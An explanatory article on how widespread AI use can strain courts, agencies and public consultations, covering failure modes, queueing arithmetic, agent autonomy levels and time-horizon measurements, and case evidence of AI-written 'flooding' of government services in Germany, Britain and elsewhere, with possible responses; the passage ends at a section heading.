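# Systemic Risks from Advanced AI to Social Institutions, and Whether Today's Rules Will Fit More Autonomous Systems

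## What institutional risk from AI is, and how it differs from direct harm

Institutional risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that widespread use of AI leaves a court, an election, a market or a public agency less able to do its work, even when no single use breaks a rule or injures anyone. For example, a benefits office can fall months behind when people use AI to write thousands of good appeals, even though each person has the right to appeal. Scholars of law, politics and AI safety have described such problems under several names since about 2019. The subject has become more practical since then because companies now sell AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, while most institutions' rules date from a time when people did the filing, trading, campaigning and deciding.

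### Terms

An institution is a lasting set of roles and rules through which a society settles matters. Courts, public agencies, elections and markets are all institutions, although no single body runs a market.

Direct harm is damage that a particular AI output or action does to identifiable people. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, opens with a clear case. In January 2024, automated phone calls using a synthetic copy of Joe Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire and urged them to "save" their vote for November. Particular voters received the calls, and investigators in several states set out to find who made them.

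Systemic risk here means the risk that many uses of AI together impair how an institution works. A court, for example, is impaired when its judges can no longer decide claims properly or in reasonable time. A heavier caseload alone is not impairment. If a court receives twice as many claims because poor tenants can at last write them, it may be doing its job better than before. Economists use the term for the risk that linked failures will collapse a whole financial system. European Union law gives it a narrower sense tied to the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products.

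An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts through software tools to reach a goal, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a 2026 study by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues of how people use OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes agentic tools as using outside software, inspecting files, executing commands and creating or changing documents. Autonomy is how much an AI system does, and for how long, without a person approving its steps.

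### Governance as a loop

Explaining how AI could impair an institution requires an account of how a healthy one works. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use a model from the political scientists David Easton and Karl Deutsch, who in the 1960s described government as a system for handling information. In the input stage, citizens send in demands, preferences and facts by voting, suing, petitioning, protesting or filling in forms. In the processing stage, officials, judges and legislators sort these and decide. In the feedback stage, the institution publishes its decision and reasons, which people use to appeal, complain or vote differently next time, and the cycle starts again.

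Each stage depends on the one before. If a transport agency cannot tell what residents want from a bus route, careful deliberation by its staff will not help. If the staff decide well but nobody can follow the reasons, residents have nothing to contest. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore look for places where AI weakens the connection between stages, and they name seven failure modes:

- When many people think and write with a few similarly tuned models, the range of arguments and ways of framing a problem in public debate narrows (*belief homogenization*).
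- An assistant that remembers its user and aims to please can harden whatever that user already believes, in private conversations that nobody else can challenge (*belief reinforcement*).
- Cheap, plausible submissions exceed what an agency's staff can read and decide (*congested bureaucracy*).
- Producing believable content costs far less than checking it, so corrections arrive too late or reach too few people (*epistemic flood*).
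- Officials and companies rely on systems whose reasons nobody can verify, at a volume nobody can review, behind trade secrecy and contracts (*unauditable authority*).
- A government that buys a model also takes on the values its developer trained into it, and so hands some choices from elected officials to a company (*normative centralization*).
- As AI replaces human work, thought and participation, citizens lose several kinds of leverage over the state at once, while the owners of AI gain influence (*power concentration*).

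Alignment, the usual aim of AI safety research, means training a model to behave as its developers and users intend. Better alignment does little about three of the modes listed (congestion, the epistemic flood and the concentration of power), since these come from cost and scale. Homogenization, reinforcement and the export of values come partly from alignment itself, because the training that makes a model agreeable and safe also narrows what it will say. Technical progress would help most directly with unauditable authority, through methods for checking whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its output.

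Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues hold that all seven are already visible to some degree, but their examples show only that the mechanisms are real and that institutions are vulnerable to them. Activists did not need AI to overwhelm election offices with records requests after the 2020 US election, when Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to retrieving documents. A fake video of President Zelenskyy calling on Ukrainians to surrender appeared in March 2022, before AI generation tools were widespread, and the Ukrainian government quickly refuted it. Only evidence from particular institutions can show whether AI has triggered these mechanisms at scale.

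### A consultation in which every comment is genuine

The paper's clearest example is a public-comment process, in which an agency invites the public to respond to a proposed rule before adopting it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that even if the agency verifies identities well enough that nobody can pose as many people, it can still go wrong when everyone uses AI to help write. Its staff have learned to treat coherence, polish, careful argument and volume as rough signs of how much people know and care, but those signs are only informative when writing well takes effort.

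In a hypothetical example, a town proposes to close a street to cars. Three hundred shopkeepers and residents would lose heavily, and six thousand people would mildly enjoy the quiet. When a decent letter takes an evening to write, half of the three hundred write one and almost none of the six thousand do. The agency receives about 150 letters against the closure and correctly concludes that a small group has a great deal at stake. If a letter takes only two minutes, all three hundred write, and so do three thousand of the mild supporters. Every letter is a page and a half long, well organized and sincere. Staff who still treat a careful letter as a sign of high stakes mistake the ten-to-one majority for deeply committed supporters and overlook the people with the most to lose.

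A letter used to show that the writer's stake in an issue outweighed the effort of writing. As that effort falls towards zero, a letter shows only that the writer has some preference. An agency can give letters too much weight, but it can also give them too little if its staff grow cynical and discount all fluent letters, including the shopkeepers'.

Because comments are not votes, an agency can avoid most of this mistake by using them only for their facts and arguments and ignoring their number and polish, though its staff must still read everything. The old filter was also unfair. It favoured people with free evenings, a good education or a lobbyist, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that organized and wealthy groups have long dominated such channels. AI help may bring in people who always had something to say, but the agency loses its way of weighing those voices as it gains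 them. The paper suggests replacing open letter-writing with platforms where people vote on one another's statements, or with citizen panels chosen by lot, both of which depend less on volume. They still need a reliable way to check that each participant is a real person.

### Where the difference from direct harm lies

No one in the street-closure case acts maliciously or breaks the law, and this is the main difference between systemic risk and direct harm. The usual defences against direct harm, such as content filters, access controls and case-by-case enforcement, work by identifying individual harmful items. They can reduce fraud and impersonation, which also burden institutions, but they would not stop a million lawful, courteous, accurate submissions.

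The damage also grows unevenly. Direct harm rises roughly in step with the number of harmful acts, so twice as many frauds make about twice as many victims, but delays in a queue can grow much faster than demand. In the simplest textbook model, where requests arrive at random and one office handles them in turn, the average wait in days is 1/(*c* − *a*), where *c* is the number of requests the office can handle per day and *a* is the number that arrive. An office that can handle 100 requests a day and receives 90 keeps people waiting a tenth of a day on average. At 99 requests the average wait is a full day, so ten per cent more demand makes the delay ten times longer. Above 100 the formula no longer applies, because the backlog grows every day until the office hires staff, turns people away or decides less carefully. Real offices are more complicated, but in most of them delays stay short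 until demand nears capacity and then grow quickly. An agency's ability to keep up today is therefore weak evidence of how it would cope with a fifth more requests.

Blame is also harder to assign. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare the situation to what game theorists call a congestion game, in which many people share a limited resource, here the attention of officials. Each person does better by submitting more, but the added submissions slow the channel for everyone. No single applicant caused the delay, and neither did the company whose model drafted one letter in a thousand. Courts and regulators mostly work by finding a responsible party, so they have little basis for acting.

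Finally, the damaged institution can be the one that would have to repair the damage. A fraud victim can go to the police and the courts, but this helps less if the courts themselves have slowed down. Legislatures and agencies also write the rules for AI, often after public consultations like those described above. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI safety researchers should care about institutions mainly because somebody has to decide what counts as safe and hold developers to it.

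### Where the idea comes from

Writers on AI risk once divided dangers into accidents, where a system does something its makers did not intend, and misuse, where a person uses it to do harm. In a 2019 Lawfare essay, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step before the damage. They proposed a third category, structural risk, which concerns how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. For example, if AI made it easier to locate a country's hidden nuclear forces, rival governments would have more reason to strike early in a crisis, even though no system had malfunctioned and nobody had misused one.

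The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha made a similar argument about European law in 2021. Smuha distinguished harm to individuals, harm to groups and harm to society. Harm to society damages an interest that everyone shares, such as equal treatment or the integrity of elections. Legal enforcement mostly depends on an injured person complaining, and when a loss is small and spread across everyone, nobody may have sufficient reason or legal standing to do so. Smuha looked for remedies in environmental law, under which public bodies monitor pollution and citizens can demand information without first proving a personal injury.

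*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways an AI catastrophe could unfold over time. In the usual picture, which the paper calls decisive, a superintelligent machine causes a sudden catastrophe. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions such as misinformation, loss of privacy and economic instability weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until a further shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. The paper compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually trivial but significant in total. The argument depends on a critical threshold, and the paper leaves the question of where that threshold lies to other work. Without an answer, the hypothesis describes a possible path but gives no way to tell how far along it society is. One can accept the mechanism for a single institution, as with the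 queue above, and still doubt that it applies to civilization as a whole.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), by Uuk and colleagues, narrowed 1,781 documents to 86 and drew from them 13 categories of risk and 50 contributing sources. The categories include democracy, discrimination, warfare and harm to non-humans. The review found that these risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually. It does not assess whether any of them is plausible, so its list shows only what academics worry about. A category as broad as "democracy" also gives a regulator little to act on. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues specify which stage of an institution's work fails and how. Their argument is close to a 2025 one about "gradual disempowerment", the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over human roles, but they look for the particular places where it would happen.

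### How much agents do on their own

None of the mechanisms so far requires an AI system to act alone. In the street-closure case, a person with a chatbot is enough. As agents take over more of the work, how much worse these problems become depends on how much freedom a user gives an agent and how much the agent can finish. People often confuse the two.

Engineers have graded autonomy since Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and the car industry has its own levels of driving automation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes five levels for AI agents and names each after the role left to the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts the same five, with stricter controls at the higher levels. The right-hand column below applies the five levels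 to an invented case of a tenant who wants a deposit back.

| User's role | Who does what | The tenant's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs every action | The tenant asks for a paragraph and pastes it into the form |
| Collaborator | User and agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any point | They draft the claim in turns |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for knowledge and preferences | The agent builds the claim and asks what settlement would be acceptable |
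| Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it fails, meets a high risk or needs permission | The agent prepares everything and asks for one click before filing |
| Observer | The agent plans and does everything, and the user can read the logs and switch it off | The agent notices that the deposit is late, files, answers the landlord and appeals |

Designers and users choose the level of autonomy, and a very capable model can run at the lowest one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that at the approver level, people who face a stream of requests may start approving them without reading. The record would then show human approval for steps that nobody had reviewed.

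Sources disagree on whether any system has reached the top level of autonomy yet. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* places two research systems at that level: Voyager, which plays the game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which runs experiments and writes papers. Both run without consulting anyone, but within a narrow setting that people chose. The disagreement is mostly over whether full autonomy is judged by the user's role or by the system's independence in the world at large.

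As for what agents can finish, the best-known yardstick comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large set, gives the tasks to an agent, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In the usual form, with *t* for the human time and two fitted numbers *a* and *b*, the chance of success is

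*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* ln *t*)).

The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. It describes how long the task takes a person, and the agent may need far more or less time. The 80% horizon is always shorter, and much shorter when *b* is small, meaning that success declines slowly as tasks get longer.

Horizons have grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and that its successor, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published on 20 November 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as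 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, since many of those times are estimates. The doubling time changed by less than ten per cent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so progress from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours.

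A larger doubt is whether test tasks resemble real work. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check. Designing new evaluations takes judgment, and when METR asked models to do it, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best model had still improved from clearly below the required standard to borderline within a year. The research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard it expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to examine the length of tasks that agents there complete four times in five. Faisal puts that length at about 16 minutes for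 OpenAI and nine for Google, and Naam calculates that estimates derived from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

Much of the gap between 16 minutes and a working week comes from requiring 80% reliability. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures. In October, agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March, the shares were 23% and 13%. Using the middle of each band, the formula above gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours for October and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, the same as Faisal's figure. For March, it gives about 50 minutes and 13 minutes. These estimates are crude because each curve rests on only two points, and OpenAI's staff may have given agents harder tasks as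 the year went on. Still, it seems that the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% horizon grew by only about three minutes.

Because of this unevenness, present agents are better suited to adding to an institution's workload than to reducing it, except on narrow tasks whose results staff can check quickly. A claimant whose agent fails half the time can run it again, and the failed attempts may land on a clerk's desk too. An agency that wants an agent to decide claims cannot rely on repeated attempts. Use of agents is growing. Johnston and colleagues found that more than a tenth of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who had asked for at least one piece of work that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Even where use is heaviest, people still set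 the direction. In its September post *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says its agents can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction, while staff choose the priorities and judge the results.

### Four premises and a test

Rules for courts, elections, markets and agencies rest on assumptions about the people who use them. Most of these assumptions are unwritten because nobody expected them to fail. Four come up repeatedly.

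Anyone may file a claim or request a record, and the offices that must answer have coped because the effort involved deters most people. AI makes a low-effort request look like a high-effort one, and a chatbot at the operator level is enough to do this. When effort no longer limits volume, the result is flooding, which is a rise in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI use, that strains the body receiving them.

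Appeals, audits and emergency powers depend on events moving slowly enough for an official to notice a problem and act before it has run its course. That remains possible when an AI assistant waits for its user at each step, but not when agents respond to one another while their users only observe.

When an official makes a decision, an identifiable person is responsible for it. A court can summon her, question her under oath and punish her for lying, and she knows this when she decides. A model has no reputation or liberty to lose. As users move from directing an agent to approving its requests and then to reading its logs, it becomes less clear who made a decision.

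Direct harm is a traceable event. Incident-reporting duties, rules of evidence and lawsuits all depend on something having happened to a particular person on a particular day. When an agency slowly gets worse at listening, there is no such event, however autonomous the AI system is.

Assessing a rule means finding out which premise it depends on, whether that premise still holds with AI as people use it today, whether it would hold for agents that work for weeks while the user only observes, and who can change the rule and how quickly. A rule transfers if it still achieves its purpose when applied to AI that is more capable and autonomous than the AI it was written for. The street consultation depends on the effort of writing comments to limit how many arrive, a premise that already holds poorly. It would hold even less well if agents watched for new consultations and commented on their users'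 behalf without being asked. The agency could change how it weighs comments within months, but if a statute requires it to accept and consider every comment, only the legislature can change that requirement.

Speed belongs in the test because AI capabilities can grow much faster than legislatures can change the law. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months continued, agents could finish tasks a hundred times as long after the two years a legislature might need to amend a statute. At the slower pace that OpenAI's internal figures imply, about five months per doubling at the 50% level, the tasks would be nearly thirty times as long.

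## Government services facing AI-written requests

Some public offices can no longer rely on the effort of writing a request to limit how many they receive. Until May 2026, no development application to the City of Sydney had drawn more than 800 submissions. Then a go-kart track risked losing its lease because of competing demands on the car park it uses. The operator appealed for help on social media, and supporters sent in 3,682 submissions with the help of AI, almost all in favour of the track. The operator gleefully estimated that council staff would need 45 days to read the 345,000 words, according to RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood*.

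That comes to only about 94 words per submission. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, one person could read them all in 24 hours. The estimate of 45 days makes sense only if staff spend five or six minutes logging, checking and sorting each one, which is plausible for a planning office. Nobody has measured how much of the surge came from AI and how much from the appeal on social media.

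### A search across 12 countries

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) is the broadest attempt so far to find out whether such surges are common. It distinguishes quantitative flooding, a rise in the number of requests, from qualitative flooding, a rise in the complexity of each request. Either can happen without the other.

The search covered 13 areas of government, from benefits and tax to public consultations, in 12 countries. A language model with web access proposed 2,288 services that AI-driven demand might affect. Further rounds of the model gathered evidence on nearly all of them and reviewed it sceptically, and a human reviewer made the final decision on each. To enter the dataset, a case had to meet three conditions:

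- There is a specific, plausible way in which AI makes this service cheaper to use.
- Official statements or another good source show a matching change in demand. A rising line in the volume figures alone does not count.
- The affected body, or a reputable outside source such as an established newspaper, has itself attributed the change to AI.

Fewer than one in twenty services passed, leaving 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Officials made the link to AI in 58 cases, and only outside sources made it in the other 26. Requests grew longer or more complex in 76 cases (90%) and more numerous in 50 (60%), and both happened in 42. Justice and legal services had the most cases (19), followed by complaints to regulators (10) and benefits (9).

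Most of the people involved seem to be acting in good faith. Exceptions include Brazilians who sought disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates, and organized campaigns in the United States that challenged other people's voter registrations in bulk.

### People still submit the requests by hand

Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence of software agents navigating government websites, although the phrase "agentic flooding" suggests this. In 87% of their cases, a language model cheaply produced legally sophisticated text, and in almost all of them a person did everything else, such as finding the right portal, filling in the form and sending it. Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include ordinary chatbots that can search the web. On the five-level scale of autonomy, most of this activity is near the bottom, with the user as operator or collaborator.

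The strain that public bodies report today comes from a fairly modest use of AI, in which a person still spends some time on every request. That time limits how many requests one person will send, and a more autonomous agent would make it unnecessary.

The finding is more reliable for letters than for forms, because officials can often recognise a chatbot's prose, but a form with ten short boxes looks the same whether a person or an agent filled it in. Agents may already be completing some of these forms unnoticed.

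In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, describes asking an agent called OpenClaw whether his house's council tax band, which determines his local property tax, was fair compared with his neighbours'. It answered that his band was higher than all of theirs and suggested next steps. Loosemore stopped it there, but he believes it would have gone on to compare floor areas and past sale prices, write an appeal and file it, for about 12p. *When AI floods government services* (2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, adds that agents with access to personal data could look for unclaimed benefits and apply for them, or telephone an office with a synthetic voice. The technology for such calls exists, but few people use it yet.

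### How far the evidence goes

Schmitz and colleagues state that their method supports no causal or quantitative claim about how common flooding is or what part AI plays in it. They searched only for positive cases and did not count services where nothing had changed. Only 25 of the 84 cases have yearly figures, and some of those figures start to rise before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They included a case only if somebody had publicly blamed AI, which probably excludes many real cases but may also admit some where an overstretched office blamed AI because it was convenient. They argue that the pattern should be taken seriously because, if it were false, officials in many countries and many kinds of service would all have to be making the same mistake.

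They also describe the strain so far as moderate and think acute operational collapse is unlikely. Some coverage was more alarming. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* opens with a warning that authorities will soon run out of capacity unless they act quickly.

Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, pensions and health insurance, show how hard it is to isolate AI's share of an increase in cases. Some of these courts attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-written claims, and Schmitz and colleagues mention letters of more than 4,000 pages. The rise has continued. Sell's *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (2026) quotes figures from three campaign groups on challenges to decisions by jobcentres, the offices that pay basic unemployment benefit. Between January and July 2026, objections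 rose by 31% on the year before, lawsuits by 19% and urgent applications to the courts by 125%.

Those campaigners point to harsher decisions. Germany has recently replaced its basic benefit with a stricter one, and in November taz described a father who no longer receives money for his children under the new rules. People whose payments have stopped file urgent applications, so an increase in stopped payments would raise the number of applications much as chatbot use would. The two may well reinforce each other, since people who lose benefits can now use a chatbot to contest the decision.

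The courts cannot count the filings written with AI, because claimants rarely say that they used it. According to Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026), judges at that social court believe from experience that AI helped to write a considerable share of the filings on basic benefit, particularly those from people without a lawyer, and a smaller share in fields such as pensions.

A court can sometimes cope with a surge in cases. The president of the social court in Duisburg writes in Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) that much suggests AI was the main reason for a jump in urgent applications, above all in the second half of 2025. Yet the backlog grew by only 4.4% that year, and the average case took 13.65 months, down from 14.8. If that average includes urgent cases, the jump could have lowered it, because urgent cases finish quickly. Even so, the small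 growth in the backlog suggests that the court was under pressure but still coping.

British reports from November 2026 rely more on the impressions of staff. 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian investigation, includes an estimate from a senior caseworker in one MP's office that AI had some part in about half the emails the office receives. An association of local government lawyers said that most complaints had grown to as much as ten times their former length, and that the longest it knew of ran to about 200 pages. Thomas (2026) reports in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* that Newport City Council, in Wales, spoke of a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints that is "only growing".

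Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom-of-information requests in 2025–26, only 5% more than its previous peak. In guidance quoted by The MJ, the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates such requests in the UK, said that AI "may explain" the rise that many authorities saw in 2025.

### What a little more work does to a queue

How much a 5% increase in requests matters depends on how close an office already is to its limit. If an office can handle 1,000 requests a week and 950 arrive, each request spends an average of 48 minutes of a 40-hour working week there, according to the queue formula given earlier (the M/M/1 model). If arrivals rise by about 4%, to 990, the average becomes five times as long, or four hours.

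If 1,200 requests arrive each week, the office's backlog grows by 200 a week and reaches 10,400 after a year, which is more than ten weeks of work.

Longer requests can also create a backlog, even if their number doesn't increase. Suppose arrivals stay at 950 a week, but each request takes 30% longer because staff must read twelve pages instead of two and check citations that may not exist. Capacity falls to 1,000/1.3, or about 769 a week, and the backlog grows by about 181 a week. An increase of just over 5% in the time per request would be enough for the office to fall behind. Managers who track only the number of incoming letters would get no warning. Longer or more complicated letters are the most common form of flooding in the dataset.

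### Effort as a filter

Offices have been able to run so close to their limits because many people who could make a request never do. In the simplest economic model, a person files a claim when *p* × *v* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of success, *v* is the value of success and *c* is the money value of the time and trouble of filing. For someone with a one-in-three chance of winning €600, a claim is worth €200 on average. If the paperwork takes a weekend that she values at €250, she doesn't file. If a chatbot reduces *c* to €10, she files, but so does someone with a one-in-fifty chance of winning the same €600, whose claim is worth €12.

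The old filter therefore kept out many hopeless claims along with some good ones. It was also a poor test of merit, because *c* is far lower for a retired solicitor than for someone who struggles with official language. German results suggest how many valid claims the filter may have kept out. According to the campaign groups' figures in Sell's article, about a third of the lawsuits against jobcentres that ended in 2025 led to a full or partial correction. Of the successful objections, 51% succeeded because of the agency's own errors or omissions.

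Without a chatbot, many of these claimants would probably have no help at all. A question put to the federal government in the Bundestag puts the number of specialist lawyers in social law at 1,619, compared with 11,314 in employment law. Nobody has yet shown that AI-written claims succeed as often as others, and Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI improves a German claimant's chances.

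The effort of writing also told the reader something about the writer. This is difficult to measure in a public office, but *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) measured it in a job market. In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a tool that wrote a cover letter for any job with one click. Employers could not see who had it. The paper covers more than five million applications for over 100,000 jobs, from before and after the launch. It scores how closely each letter was tailored to the job by comparing the distinctive words in the letter and the advertisement.

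Before the AI tool arrived, employers were clearly more likely to contact workers whose cover letters were tailored to the job. Afterwards, the link between tailoring and being contacted weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and getting an offer disappeared. Workers who had written the most generic letters gained most from the tool, so letters became more alike. Even for letters written without the tool, the link between tailoring and being contacted weakened by 36%. Some of those workers may have used other AI, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, but employers seem to have begun distrusting good letters in general. Careful writers lost part of their advantage because other people could now easily produce similar letters.

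Employers turned to the platform's reputation score instead, and the link between a worker's score and being contacted grew by 22%. That favours established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages, so the market adapted, at least over the five months after the launch.

A court has less room to adapt than an employer. An employer with fifty applications can skim the letters and sort by reputation, but an official cannot give priority to people who have won appeals before. The official must still read each letter, even when it has lost its value as a signal. In a June 2026 statement, the German judges' association NRV (2026) stressed that courts must examine AI-generated arguments carefully, including the false ones.

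### Which services are most exposed

Schmitz and colleagues turn these considerations into 13 factors that an agency can use to assess each of its services. Factors 1 to 5 concern how likely flooding is, and factors 6 to 13 concern how much harm it would do.

| Factor | The risk is higher when |
|---|---|
| 1. Capability | agents are good at the steps involved, such as using a browser |
| 2. Access | those agents are cheap and open to everyone |
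| 3. Interface | the service is easy for software to use and requires no visit in person |
| 4. Effort | applying has always taken a lot of work |
| 5. Benefit | a successful request is worth a lot to the person |
| 6–9. Efficiency and flexibility | the service cannot absorb a surge, for example because it lacks standard data formats |
| 10. Budgets and entitlements | these are rigid |
| 11. Legal duties | the law prescribes work that staff must do on every request |
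| 12. Assumed take-up | the budget relies on many entitled people never applying |
| 13. Later costs | each success leads to a payment or a court case |

Court claims and tax returns score badly on several of these factors. Most of the factors can be judged today without forecasting AI progress. But the list comes mainly from theory and from earlier surges in demand. The paper does not classify its own 84 cases by these factors or test whether the factors predict which services get into trouble.

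### Which responses would still work against agents

Governments had responded explicitly to flooding in 56% of the cases. They brought in AI tools of their own in 21 cases, made requesting harder in 14 and redesigned the service in 13. Often they only gave advice. The ICO offers public bodies a paragraph for their websites advising people to check what an AI tool has written before sending it, and Stockport Council uses nearly identical wording in *Using AI to contact the council*. Such advice may shorten some letters today, but it will help little once an agent files requests without its user reading them.

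Fees remain a deterrent as AI agents reduce the effort of making a request. A €30 fee would still hold back a claimant with a one-in-fifty chance of €600, even if an agent did all the work. Fees are also quick to introduce where a payment system exists. The Australian government considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones.

In Germany, Deutschlandfunk's *Immer mehr KI-Klagen an Sozialgerichten* (2026) reports that Saxony and Hesse proposed a fee for claims in the social courts, over the objections of a welfare association. Benefit claimants currently pay nothing. A person asking a court for money to live on this week may not have €30 for a fee. Exempting poor people would solve that, but so many claimants in benefit disputes would qualify that few would pay. The current exemption for benefit claimants is set by federal law, so the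 state ministers who discussed the idea in November cannot change it themselves.

Charging for information requests also discourages those that mostly benefit other people. Someone who obtains a hospital's infection figures, for example, gains little personally, while thousands of patients may benefit.

Identity checks stop one campaigner from posing as a thousand citizens, and would still do so if agents were much more capable, provided the agents could not steal or buy identities. They don't stop real citizens from using agents to send requests, because a user can let an agent act under her own login. They also don't make letters shorter. South Korea has mandatory digital identity, but its online civil courts still appear in the dataset for more complex filings.

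If an office can reliably identify who is making each request, it can cap the number of requests per person, and the cap works equally well whether a human or a machine files them. Caps suit information requests better than appeals, because a family that receives six wrong decisions in a year needs six appeals, and a cap of three would leave half the errors uncorrected.

Limits on length have fewer drawbacks. Some British bodies now set word limits or require a fixed template. A language model can condense a complaint as easily as it can pad one, so people who use one can meet the limit with almost no effort. In the office with 950 long requests a week, a limit that restored the old handling time would stop the backlog from growing. It would not help an office that receives 1,200 short requests a week, and a court might need new legislation before it could refuse to read the part of a claim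 that exceeds the limit.

In the Netherlands, companies had been filing objections to property valuations on behalf of owners. A targeted reform stopped these companies from collecting fees on certain kinds of request, while ordinary owners kept their right to object. This approach works as long as people need a company to file for them, and a capable personal agent would remove that need.

Many overloaded offices want to use AI to handle AI-written requests. Mittelstand Cafe's *Sachsen-Anhalts Richterbund will KI-generierte Schriftsätze von Bürgern mit KI kontern* (2026) reports that Christian Löffler, head of the judges' association in Saxony-Anhalt, demanded professional AI tools for judges so that filings of hundreds of pages do not paralyse the courts. Wiltshire Council is considering AI that would summarise long emails and draft first replies. In the dataset, such tools nearly always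 handle a single step, such as sorting comments on a British planning consultation.

Using AI to sort and summarise requests could save enough staff time to matter. If the example office received 1,200 requests a week and each took 30% longer than before, staff would have to cut the time per request by 36% to keep up. Good summaries might achieve that for long letters. But if staff still check the facts and make the decision, and that takes half the time spent on each request, even instant reading could only double the office's capacity. Agents that file, appeal and chase replies on their own could raise demand by more than that. The office could let AI make the decisions as well, but many countries' laws restrict automated decisions, and an AI system could deny an applicant a hearing by missing the one valid argument on page 180. Loosemore expects that if governments respond to agents by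 making requests harder to submit, the result will be an arms race that both governments and citizens lose. Triage avoids that particular race, but it gives applicants a reason to tailor their requests to the AI system that reads them first.

Governments can also redesign a service so that it needs fewer requests, or requests that take less work. The NRV judges suggest a simple online route into the social courts, with built-in help that guides claimants towards the facts that matter. Jobcentres could reduce appeals by making fewer mistakes. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), by mySociety, a British charity that builds civic websites, recommends turning private benefits into shared ones wherever possible. For example, when an authority publishes its answer to an information request, the next person with the same question doesn't need to ask. mySociety also wants a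 more collaborative process for planning disputes, where one side can succeed only if the other fails, so each has reason to produce ever more text.

RadicalxChange favours software that groups opinions and looks for positions shared by people who otherwise disagree. Ten thousand letters making the same point would then count as one view. Like the voting platforms mentioned earlier, this software depends on checking that participants are real.

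Governments could best withstand AI-written benefit applications by paying people automatically when official records show that they qualify, since agents would then have no application to write. This works only for benefits that depend on facts the state already holds, and it reduces clerks' work but increases spending. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its spending forecasts on how many entitled people have claimed in the past. If nearly everyone entitled were paid, Parliament would have to find more money or reduce what each person gets. It would eventually face the same choice if agents applied for everything their users are owed.

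Redesign is also the slowest response, because it usually requires several agencies to cooperate and often needs new legislation. Large projects can take decades. All 13 redesigns in the dataset are small, such as a Korean service that checks whether the case numbers in a filing are genuine. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments start now by auditing their most exposed services, adding digital identity to them and finding out which responses the law allows. They think governments that don't prepare may again fall back on fees and other barriers, because little else is available once a surge has begun.

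## US federal courts and the rise in self-represented cases

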